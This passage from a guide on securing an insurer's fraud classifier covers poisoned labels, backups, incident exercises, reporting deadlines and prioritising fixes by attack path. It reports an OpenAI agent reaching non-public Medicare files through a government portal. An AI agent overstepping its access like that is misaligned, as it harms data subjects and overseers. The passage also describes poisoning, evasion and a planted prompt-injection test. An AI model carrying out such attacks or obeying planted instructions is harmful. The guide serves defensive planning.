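The insurer can estimate $D$ from its own checks. If 5% of the handler's labels are false, relabelling 20 of his claims each month has about a 35% chance of finding none of them. The chance of finding none for $n$ months in a row is $0.35^n$, which falls below 1% in the fifth month. Taking $D$ as 150 days gives a retention period of 182 days for the classifiers. This assumes that a single disputed label is enough to raise suspicion, which is optimistic, so a year would be safer. The insurer has to keep the logs and labelling history for as long as the classifiers, or the team will have a clean classifier but no way to tell when the false labels began.

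The insurer could keep every daily snapshot for 60 days and one per month after that, rather than keeping them all for a year. If it has to go back further than 60 days, it could lose up to a month of good labels. Old snapshots contain injury claims, and privacy law limits how long the insurer may keep those. It may have to delete the claims earlier and keep only the classifiers, which also need protection because they can reveal some training records.

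### The outage with and without an older model

Without a clean version, the insurer has to rebuild. The handler labelled 400 claims a month, or about 1,000 in 75 days. Checking them at six minutes each would take 100 hours, or four days for five colleagues each spending five hours a day on it.

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Confirm the poisoning and find the affected labels | 3 |
| Relabel 1,000 claims | 4 |
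| Retrain | 1 |
| Test and approve the new classifier | 2 |
| Total | 10 |

If the insurer had kept the March classifier, it could have loaded it, checked the fixed claims and approved it in half a day. Rebuilding would still have taken ten days, but the March classifier would have been in use for nearly all of that time.

The estimate depends on the insurer knowing who entered each label. If it had lost the handlers' names, it would have to recheck all 60,000 labels from those 75 days. Even if all sixty handlers spent five hours a day on this, it would take 20 days instead of four and lengthen the outage from 10 days to 26. Discarding the 60,000 labels would be faster, but the new classifier would have no training examples of frauds that appeared in the spring.

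The March classifier hasn't learned to detect those frauds either. It may also have flaws that the team has since fixed, and its old libraries may have known vulnerabilities. Before using the classifier, the team should check its list of model flaws and test the classifier on the repair shop's known frauds, because the handler may have started earlier than the evidence so far suggests. If the March classifier misses these frauds too, the team has to go back to an earlier version. If the classifier the team restores needs old libraries, it should run on an isolated server.

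### Working without the model

Some incidents leave no usable version of the model, so the insurer also needs a way to process claims by hand. If a manual fraud check takes ten minutes and each of the sixty handlers can spare an hour a day, they can check 360 of the day's 1,200 claims. The other 840 would wait, and after ten working days the backlog would be 8,400 claims.

The insurer could instead pay the smallest 840 claims each day without a fraud check and have the handlers check the rest. If 1% of the small claims are frauds that the classifier would have caught, averaging £300 each, this costs about £2,500 a day, or £25,000 over ten days. If the older classifier is ready to take over after half a day, the cost falls to about £1,250. An executive should set the limit below which claims are paid unchecked before an incident, without pressure to decide quickly. Few people should know the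 limit, because a fraudster who learned it would file claims just below it.

Handlers who have relied on the score for two years may have forgotten how to spot a staged accident. They need a short checklist and practice, such as one morning every three months with the scores hidden. Staff who use the agent need to keep the access rights and knowledge to do its work themselves.

### Rehearsing the plan

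NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* tells organisations to review their incident response and business continuity plans. Cyber Daily reports that security agencies give similar advice and also want organisations to test the plans, train their teams and focus on rapid containment and recovery. This advice covers cyber incidents in general, so the insurer has to design its own exercises for the models.

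An organisation could start with a two-hour discussion of an imagined incident. The organiser tells the participants that the classifier has stopped flagging one shop's claims, then adds a complication every 20 minutes: the lead data scientist is on a plane, the suspected handler is still logged in, a journalist calls. The discussion will reveal problems such as a missing phone number, or two people who each thought the other was in charge.

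A tabletop exercise won't reveal a broken backup, so twice a year an insurer's response team also has to restore an old claims classifier on a test server and compare its scores on a fixed set of 500 claims with the scores saved earlier. Someone who didn't build the classifier should do this from the written instructions. The organiser should record how long it took to reach somebody with authority, stop automatic deletion and get correct scores. If the plan allows half a day for the restoration and it takes three days, the insurer has to correct either the plan or the procedure.

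In a third exercise, a colleague adds a document to a test system, containing an instruction for the agent to email an invented record to an outside address. The team should notice the attempt, cancel the agent's tokens and list everything the agent did. The team should learn of the exercise only afterwards, but the engineer on duty needs a number to call before shutting down any real system.

### Incidents that nobody reports

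If an organisation requires project teams to report incidents to its incident response team, ENISA treats a failure to do so as a separate threat. This failure can happen at any of the ten stages of a model's life. ENISA attributes it to a lack of cybersecurity awareness and recommends training that covers attacks on machine learning.

Training will help a data scientist who doesn't know that poisoning exists, but it may not help one who knows about it, thinks the strange scores are a data error and quietly corrects them. The insurer can make reporting easier by asking staff to report symptoms, such as a sudden change in one shop's scores, and letting the response team decide whether there was an attack. Staff also need to know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

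A case in Australia shows how delays add up between organisations. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent reached non-public files through a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

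| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, which existed by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the moment Services Australia, the responsible agency, saw it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator | Nine days |

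OpenAI found the activity in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the first period. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit, since a vague warning can waste the recipient's time. But Services Australia needed only until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability itself, and an incomplete report could have let it start four weeks earlier.

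Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also criticised how OpenAI had notified the government. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's security team checked once a day. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the formal notice. A phone call to a named official would probably have saved a day and a half, but the nine days also included delays within the government after the agency had read the email, which OpenAI could not have prevented.

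In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics adds that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, and that the government will clarify when its own agencies must pass reports on. Without such protection, a company that has found its own mistake may have a reason to stay silent.

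The insurer can test the mailbox it uses for security reports by asking someone outside the company to send a message at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If nobody replies before Monday afternoon, the insurer needs a phone number that someone answers at weekends.

### Legal deadlines in the European Union

European law requires several reports on an incident, so organisations don't have to choose between reporting early and reporting completely. Under NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The early warning need include little more than the fact that an incident has happened and whether an attack seems likely.

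| Law | Who it applies to | Duty | Status or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make systems accurate, robust and secure, including against poisoning and evasion | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce those risks; report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
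| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors | Report significant incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Reporting from 11 September 2026; first warning within 24 hours |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Report major IT incidents | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
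| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | Report breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours |

Article 15 comes closest to covering incident response and recovery, because it includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, and mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from July 2026, postponed it to two dates. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that set prices for health insurance, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The insurer's fraud classifier probably falls into neither group. Its language-model supplier may fall under Article 55, for which ENISA's July note gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

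The example insurer is British, so the EU laws apply to it only where it does business in the EU, though Britain has kept the GDPR's 72-hour rule. NIS2 does not list insurance among its sectors, and an EU insurer instead reports under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. NIS2 is also a directive, so each country's own law sets the details. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the insurer's software suppliers. ENISA is setting up a single platform for their reports, but it was not yet working when ENISA published its note in July.

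Whether a poisoned classifier counts as a significant or major incident depends on the number of customers affected, the losses and the length of the disruption. The insurer should work through an example with its lawyers now and write the result into the plan. The engineer on duty can then record when the team first knew of the incident, since several deadlines run from that moment. ENISA warns that when attacks speed up, many organisations may have to report at the same time and national authorities may be unable to handle all the reports, so the insurer shouldn't count on quick help.

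### NIST's unfinished guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on two documents that could fill some of the gaps in general response plans. One, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, covers three areas: securing the parts of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first area is the best starting point for an insurer that wants to protect its classifier.

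The comment period on the draft ended on 30 January 2026, and three working sessions on its content followed in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the title stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaced "AI", but the draft keeps the old name, so searching for only one name may miss some of the material. A supplier can use the draft for ideas but can't claim to comply with a finished standard.

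The other document is a set of control overlays, each of which selects controls from the NIST 800-53 catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST reported on this work at a workshop in January 2026, where participants asked for use cases, a consistent vocabulary for AI and a profile that doesn't change too often. An organisation that uses the catalogue can apply its existing controls for backups, logging and incident response to its models now, and adjust them when NIST completes the overlays.

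## Choosing what to fix first

The insurer's list now has dozens of weaknesses, and it may have the staff and money to fix five this year. Most attacks need several weaknesses in a row, so the value of a fix depends on which attacks it interrupts and how much damage those attacks would have caused. Ranking each weakness by its own severity doesn't account for this.

### Following a path to the loss

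An attack path is a series of steps from an attacker's starting point to a loss. Paths often combine ordinary weaknesses with those of machine learning. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that ordinary weaknesses can be entry points for attacks on a model, and that weaknesses in the model can make an ordinary break-in worse.

On the insurer's poisoning path, someone gains write access to the labelled claims without permission and plants false labels. The screening misses them, and the insurer releases the poisoned classifier without noticing. The expected yearly loss is

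$$E = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times L$$

The expected yearly loss is $p_1 p_2 p_3 L$, where $p_1$ is the yearly chance of unauthorised write access, $p_2$ is the chance that screening then misses the poison, $p_3$ is the chance that the release then goes ahead with the poison undetected, and $L$ is the loss if all three happen. With invented values of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and €2 million, the expected loss is €252,000 a year.

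| Fix | What changes | Expected yearly loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | €252,000 | – |
| Tighter write access | $p_1$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | €63,000 | €189,000 |
| Better tests before release | $p_3$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | €140,000 | €112,000 |
| Both | Both | €35,000 | €217,000 |

The two separate savings add up to €301,000, which is more than the whole expected loss of €252,000. They can't be added because each fix removes a share of whatever loss remains. Tighter access removes 75% of the €252,000, leaving €63,000. The release tests then remove 44% of that, or €28,000. If the tests cost €50,000 a year, they would be worth buying on their own but not after the access fix. The insurer should recalculate the remaining savings after each fix.

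Nobody at the insurer knows whether the first chance is 0.2 or 0.1. If it is 0.1 and the fix still removes three-quarters of it, every figure in the table halves and tighter access still comes first. Staff can often agree on roughly what share of a risk a fix would remove even if they disagree about its size, but they need to know the size of the risk to decide whether the fix is worth its price.

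A fix can also block other attack paths. An intruder who can change the claims can probably copy them too. Suppose the copying succeeds half the time and the theft costs €600,000. A bribed handler, however, doesn't need to break in. Suppose the yearly chance of a bribe is 0.1, the screening and release tests work as before, and the loss is €300,000.

| Path | Expected yearly loss | Saved by tighter access | Saved by better release tests |
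|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder poisons the labels | €252,000 | €189,000 | €112,000 |
| Intruder copies the claims | €60,000 | €45,000 | €0 |
| Bribed handler poisons the labels | €18,900 | €0 | €8,400 |
| Total | €330,900 | €234,000 | €120,400 |

These totals assume that attackers don't react. If a fraudster can no longer break in and bribes a handler instead, the 0.1 goes up and tighter access saves less than the table shows.

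Some frameworks add scores instead of multiplying probabilities. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) rates how well an organisation has implemented a set of measures for its data, models and security controls, then weights and combines the ratings into scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. This method needs no probabilities and is good for finding weak or missing measures. But a high rating for one measure can offset a low rating for another, even if the two protect against different attacks. The insurer could use such a score to find candidates for repair, then use the path calculation to choose among them.

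### When one account defeats several controls

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one applies to an attacker who has already completed the earlier steps. Teams tend to estimate the chances separately, for example by asking how often the screening misses poison on an ordinary day. An attacker with a stolen administrator account might be able to open the labelled claims, switch off the screening and mark the release test as passed, which would make $p_2$ and $p_3$ both 1.

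Suppose tighter access leaves a yearly chance of 0.05, all of it from such an account. With both fixes in place, the formula gave €35,000. But the release tests save nothing here, because the thief turns them off. The correct figure is 0.05 × 1 × 1 × €2 million, or €100,000, nearly three times as much.

The error is smaller when the controls are weak. If the same account made up a quarter of the original 0.2, the expected loss before any fixes was €289,000, only 15% more than the €252,000 given by multiplication. Multiplication is therefore most misleading for an organisation that already has several good controls under one administrator.

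The insurer can give the data and the checks separate administrators, neither of whom can use the other's account. A thief with the data administrator's account would then still have to get past the screening and the tests, and the expected loss would fall back to €35,000. This saves €65,000 a year without adding any checks. Before multiplying, an assessor should list the accounts, servers and suppliers that could defeat each step, and look for any that appear more than once.

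### The case for ordinary security first

Estimates of these chances depend on what attackers actually do, and specialists disagree about that. Some argue that real attackers mostly use ordinary flaws and simple tricks, so organisations should deal with access rights, components and incident response before paying for defences specific to machine learning.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) take this view of attackers in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and say it explains why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks. In slides for a February 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and finding no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

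The researchers then studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

The researchers also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their expertise. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so an attack that uses few queries may still take a lot of human work. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that the researchers reviewed, only three reported a cost in money, and none reported people's time.

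Surveys of practitioners offer some support. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) draws on interviews with 28 organisations, most of which were not yet prepared to deal with attacks on their models. Microsoft reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. These interviews are now old and are better evidence of how prepared companies were than of what attackers did.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the survey that ENISA later cited, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about actual events. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system.

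| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably ordinary ones | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Ordinary attacks outnumber the others ten to five, but the nine vague replies could change that. Two of the three people who reported evasion doubted it was deliberate. The researchers recruited participants from their own contacts and from online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the subject. Even in a random sample, five cases out of 139 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8%.

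In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris turned the argument into advice for companies in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They rated poisoning, evasion and attacks that extract information, each for attackers with little, partial or full knowledge of the model. For an average company, they consider only evasion by attackers with little or partial knowledge realistic enough to make a robust model an important defence. They think existing tools such as differential privacy can largely deal with leaks, and rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical. An attacker with full knowledge has usually broken in already, so a robust model is a second line of defence.

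The researchers recommend changing the system around the model instead, for example by making users register, signing the training data or retraining often enough that an attack goes out of date. These measures are usually cheaper than adversarial training. But the researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, and warn that a particular company's situation may differ.

### What ordinary security leaves open

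The opposing argument is that an organisation can get its passwords, permissions and patches right and still be open to evasion, leakage and poisoning. A fraudster who rewords his claim until the classifier clears it hasn't broken into anything or computed a gradient, so he fits Apruzzese and colleagues' description of a real attacker. Their evidence is a good reason not to start with the most sophisticated attacks, but it doesn't justify ignoring evasion, since the phishing sites with the old tricks were evasion attempts.

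*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence. It also describes blind changes to the input, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries, as the most practical attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. This assumption about attackers is plausible, but nobody observed it.

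Two respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues described attacks that access controls would probably not have stopped. One said their company's users tried different comments to learn what triggered its spam and abuse filters, and shared the results. The other said a partner's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. Like the insurer's handlers, these employees were authorized to enter labels.

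Raff and colleagues also make an exception for the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers could get malicious files past it by adding text that its model associated with harmless programs. Restricting access was not an option because home users could buy the product and study it, so Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few viable remedies.

Their finding that poisoning is rare is weaker than it looks. They searched MITRE's case studies and other well-known examples and ended up with eight cases, none of which involved poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge. But they had excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages. That exclusion matters because a company loses the same amount of money to poisoned data whether the attacker used an algorithm or worked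 by hand.

The phishing study has a similar gap. Its 9,000 samples were ones the detector was unsure about, so a phishing site that it confidently labeled "harmless" would not have been among them.

Every count of incidents misses undetected attacks. Suppose that 100 organisations have a password stolen and 100 suffer evasion, and that they notice half of the thefts but only 2% of the evasions. The record then contains 50 thefts and two evasions, so 96% of attacks appear to be ordinary. Those who would fix ordinary weaknesses first fairly object that the 2% is a guess, and that a low enough guess could make any attack look common. An organisation can get a better figure only by checking cases that its model accepted.

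### What the records of incidents contain

The public databases are now large. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. Both databases depend on news reports and cover many harms unrelated to security.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Incident counts are also an unreliable guide to trends. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases reporting, while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. The paper describes underreporting as probably the much stronger effect.

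A more specialised collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), is easier to interpret. It contains 487 cases involving agents and related AI systems, and records whether anyone suffered real harm.

| How the case became public | Cases | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
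| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 cases, 285 are reports of flaws or demonstrations, and only five of those involved real harm. Counting every case as an attack would lead someone to badly overestimate how often attackers succeed. Failures without an attacker caused harm almost as often as attacks did, which is a good argument for narrow permissions and working backups, because they help with both.

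The registry can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Companies seldom report controls that worked, and the sources for 390 of the 487 cases have no information on how the controls performed. A few publishers also supply much of the material. Of the 336 cases in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

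Expert opinion doesn't match the records well either. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the experts' ranking behind the OWASP list with a ranking based on 6,639 labelled records. Agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the records, and misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts but second in the records.

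The OWASP list gives three-quarters of the weight to the experts, about 29 people, and one quarter to the records. The experts' judgments alone determine the place of data and model poisoning, because the researchers couldn't estimate how many poisoning cases their classifier had missed. About 95% of the records come from databases of software flaws, and flaws in a trained model seldom get a CVE number. The records will therefore make ordinary bugs look more important than they are. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP release.

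The records are too patchy to show which group of weaknesses causes more harm overall. Ordinary security is still the better starting point for most organisations, because one fix often blocks several paths of attack and also limits accidents. The exception is a model that outsiders can reach without breaking in and would gain from fooling. Ordinary security may not block attacks on such a model at all, so its owner shouldn't wait for ordinary security fixes to be finished before testing the model.

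### A rule for small and large organisations

A firm of 30 people that rents an assistant and trains no models should first turn on two-factor login, close unused accounts, update the systems that outsiders can reach and test a backup. Microsoft advises organisations without a working security programme to set one up before they use its machine-learning assessment. Next, the firm should remove permissions that the assistant doesn't need and block its ways of sending data out. The firm's estimates would be too rough for the multiplication, so it can count how many paths each fix interrupts instead. If a model decides something that outsiders profit from, such as refunds, someone should check a random sample of the decisions from the start.

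An organisation as large as the insurer can do more:

1. It fixes or switches off anything that an outsider could use today, in a single step, to cause severe harm. This work doesn't wait for a calculation.
2. It marks every model that outsiders can reach and would gain from fooling, and tests those models while the ordinary repairs are under way.
3. It calculates the main paths with a low and a high estimate for each chance, and checks them for shared accounts.
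4. It chooses the fix with the largest saving after costs, then recalculates before choosing the next.
5. It spends part of the budget on measuring, so that next year's estimates need less guessing.

Microsoft offers a table of starting values for the third step. It rates poisoning as low likelihood and high impact, evasion as high likelihood and medium impact, and extraction as high likelihood and low impact. Microsoft suggests that security architects, machine-learning engineers and people who test systems by attacking them fill in their own version together. At the insurer, the group might well raise the likelihood of poisoning, because sixty people can write labels.

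For the last step, Raff and colleagues recommend auditing randomly chosen predictions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. If investigators examine 600 random claims that the classifier cleared and find no manipulation, the share of cleared claims that were manipulated is probably below 0.5%. This works only if the investigators can recognise a manipulated claim.

The large organisation should also adopt some cheap defences, even if a skilled attacker could get around them. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By that reasoning, the insurer could hide exact scores from brokers this month and decide about adversarial training later.

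### Proof that a fix works

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the flaw in place. Deleting an unused account is a fix because attackers can no longer get in through it. Testing a classifier before release is a mitigation because some poisoned versions will still pass, so the insurer should ask how many.

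Breier and colleagues cite a checklist for determining whether a control exists, works without errors and achieves its purpose, and whether people follow the procedure. The table applies the checklist to the insurer's two fixes.

| Question | Tighter write access | Better release tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A current list of accounts that can change labels | A release system that refuses untested versions |
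| Does it work without errors? | A tester tries every account that lost the right, and fails | A clean version passes and an obviously poisoned one doesn't |
| Does it achieve its purpose? | A tester with an ordinary employee's account can't reach the labels in five days | The team counts how many of 40 poisoned versions get through |
| Do people follow it? | The emergency account's log shows only real emergencies | Nobody released a version without the test last quarter |

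An assessor should accept the third answer only if the same attack succeeded before the fix. If the old release tests would also have caught the 40 poisoned versions, the result doesn't show that the fix helped. The people who poison the versions should also know how the new tests work and try to get around them, as in the adaptive tests of other defences.

Suppose 36 of the 40 versions got past the old tests and 20 get past the new ones. That matches the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 in the calculation, but with only 40 versions, the true figure for the new tests could be from about 0.35 to 0.65. If the other inputs are correct, the new tests would save between €70,000 and €154,000 a year on the intruder's poisoning path. If the tests cost €100,000, the team should try more versions before it commits the money.

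One tester should also start with an administrator's account and try to switch off the screening without triggering an alarm. If she succeeds, the insurer has to redo the calculation with both later chances set to 1. Tests of an agent should include ordinary tasks with no attacker, because agents also cause failures on their own. Kumar and colleagues examined a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents and found that every case contained an attacker's instruction, so the set could not reveal those failures.

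A year without a break-in is weak evidence that tighter access worked. If the yearly chance of a break-in were still 0.2, the insurer would have an 80% chance of a year without one. It would need 14 such years in a row to rule out the old figure with 95% confidence. But a tester can find out within a week whether the old accounts still open the labelled claims.
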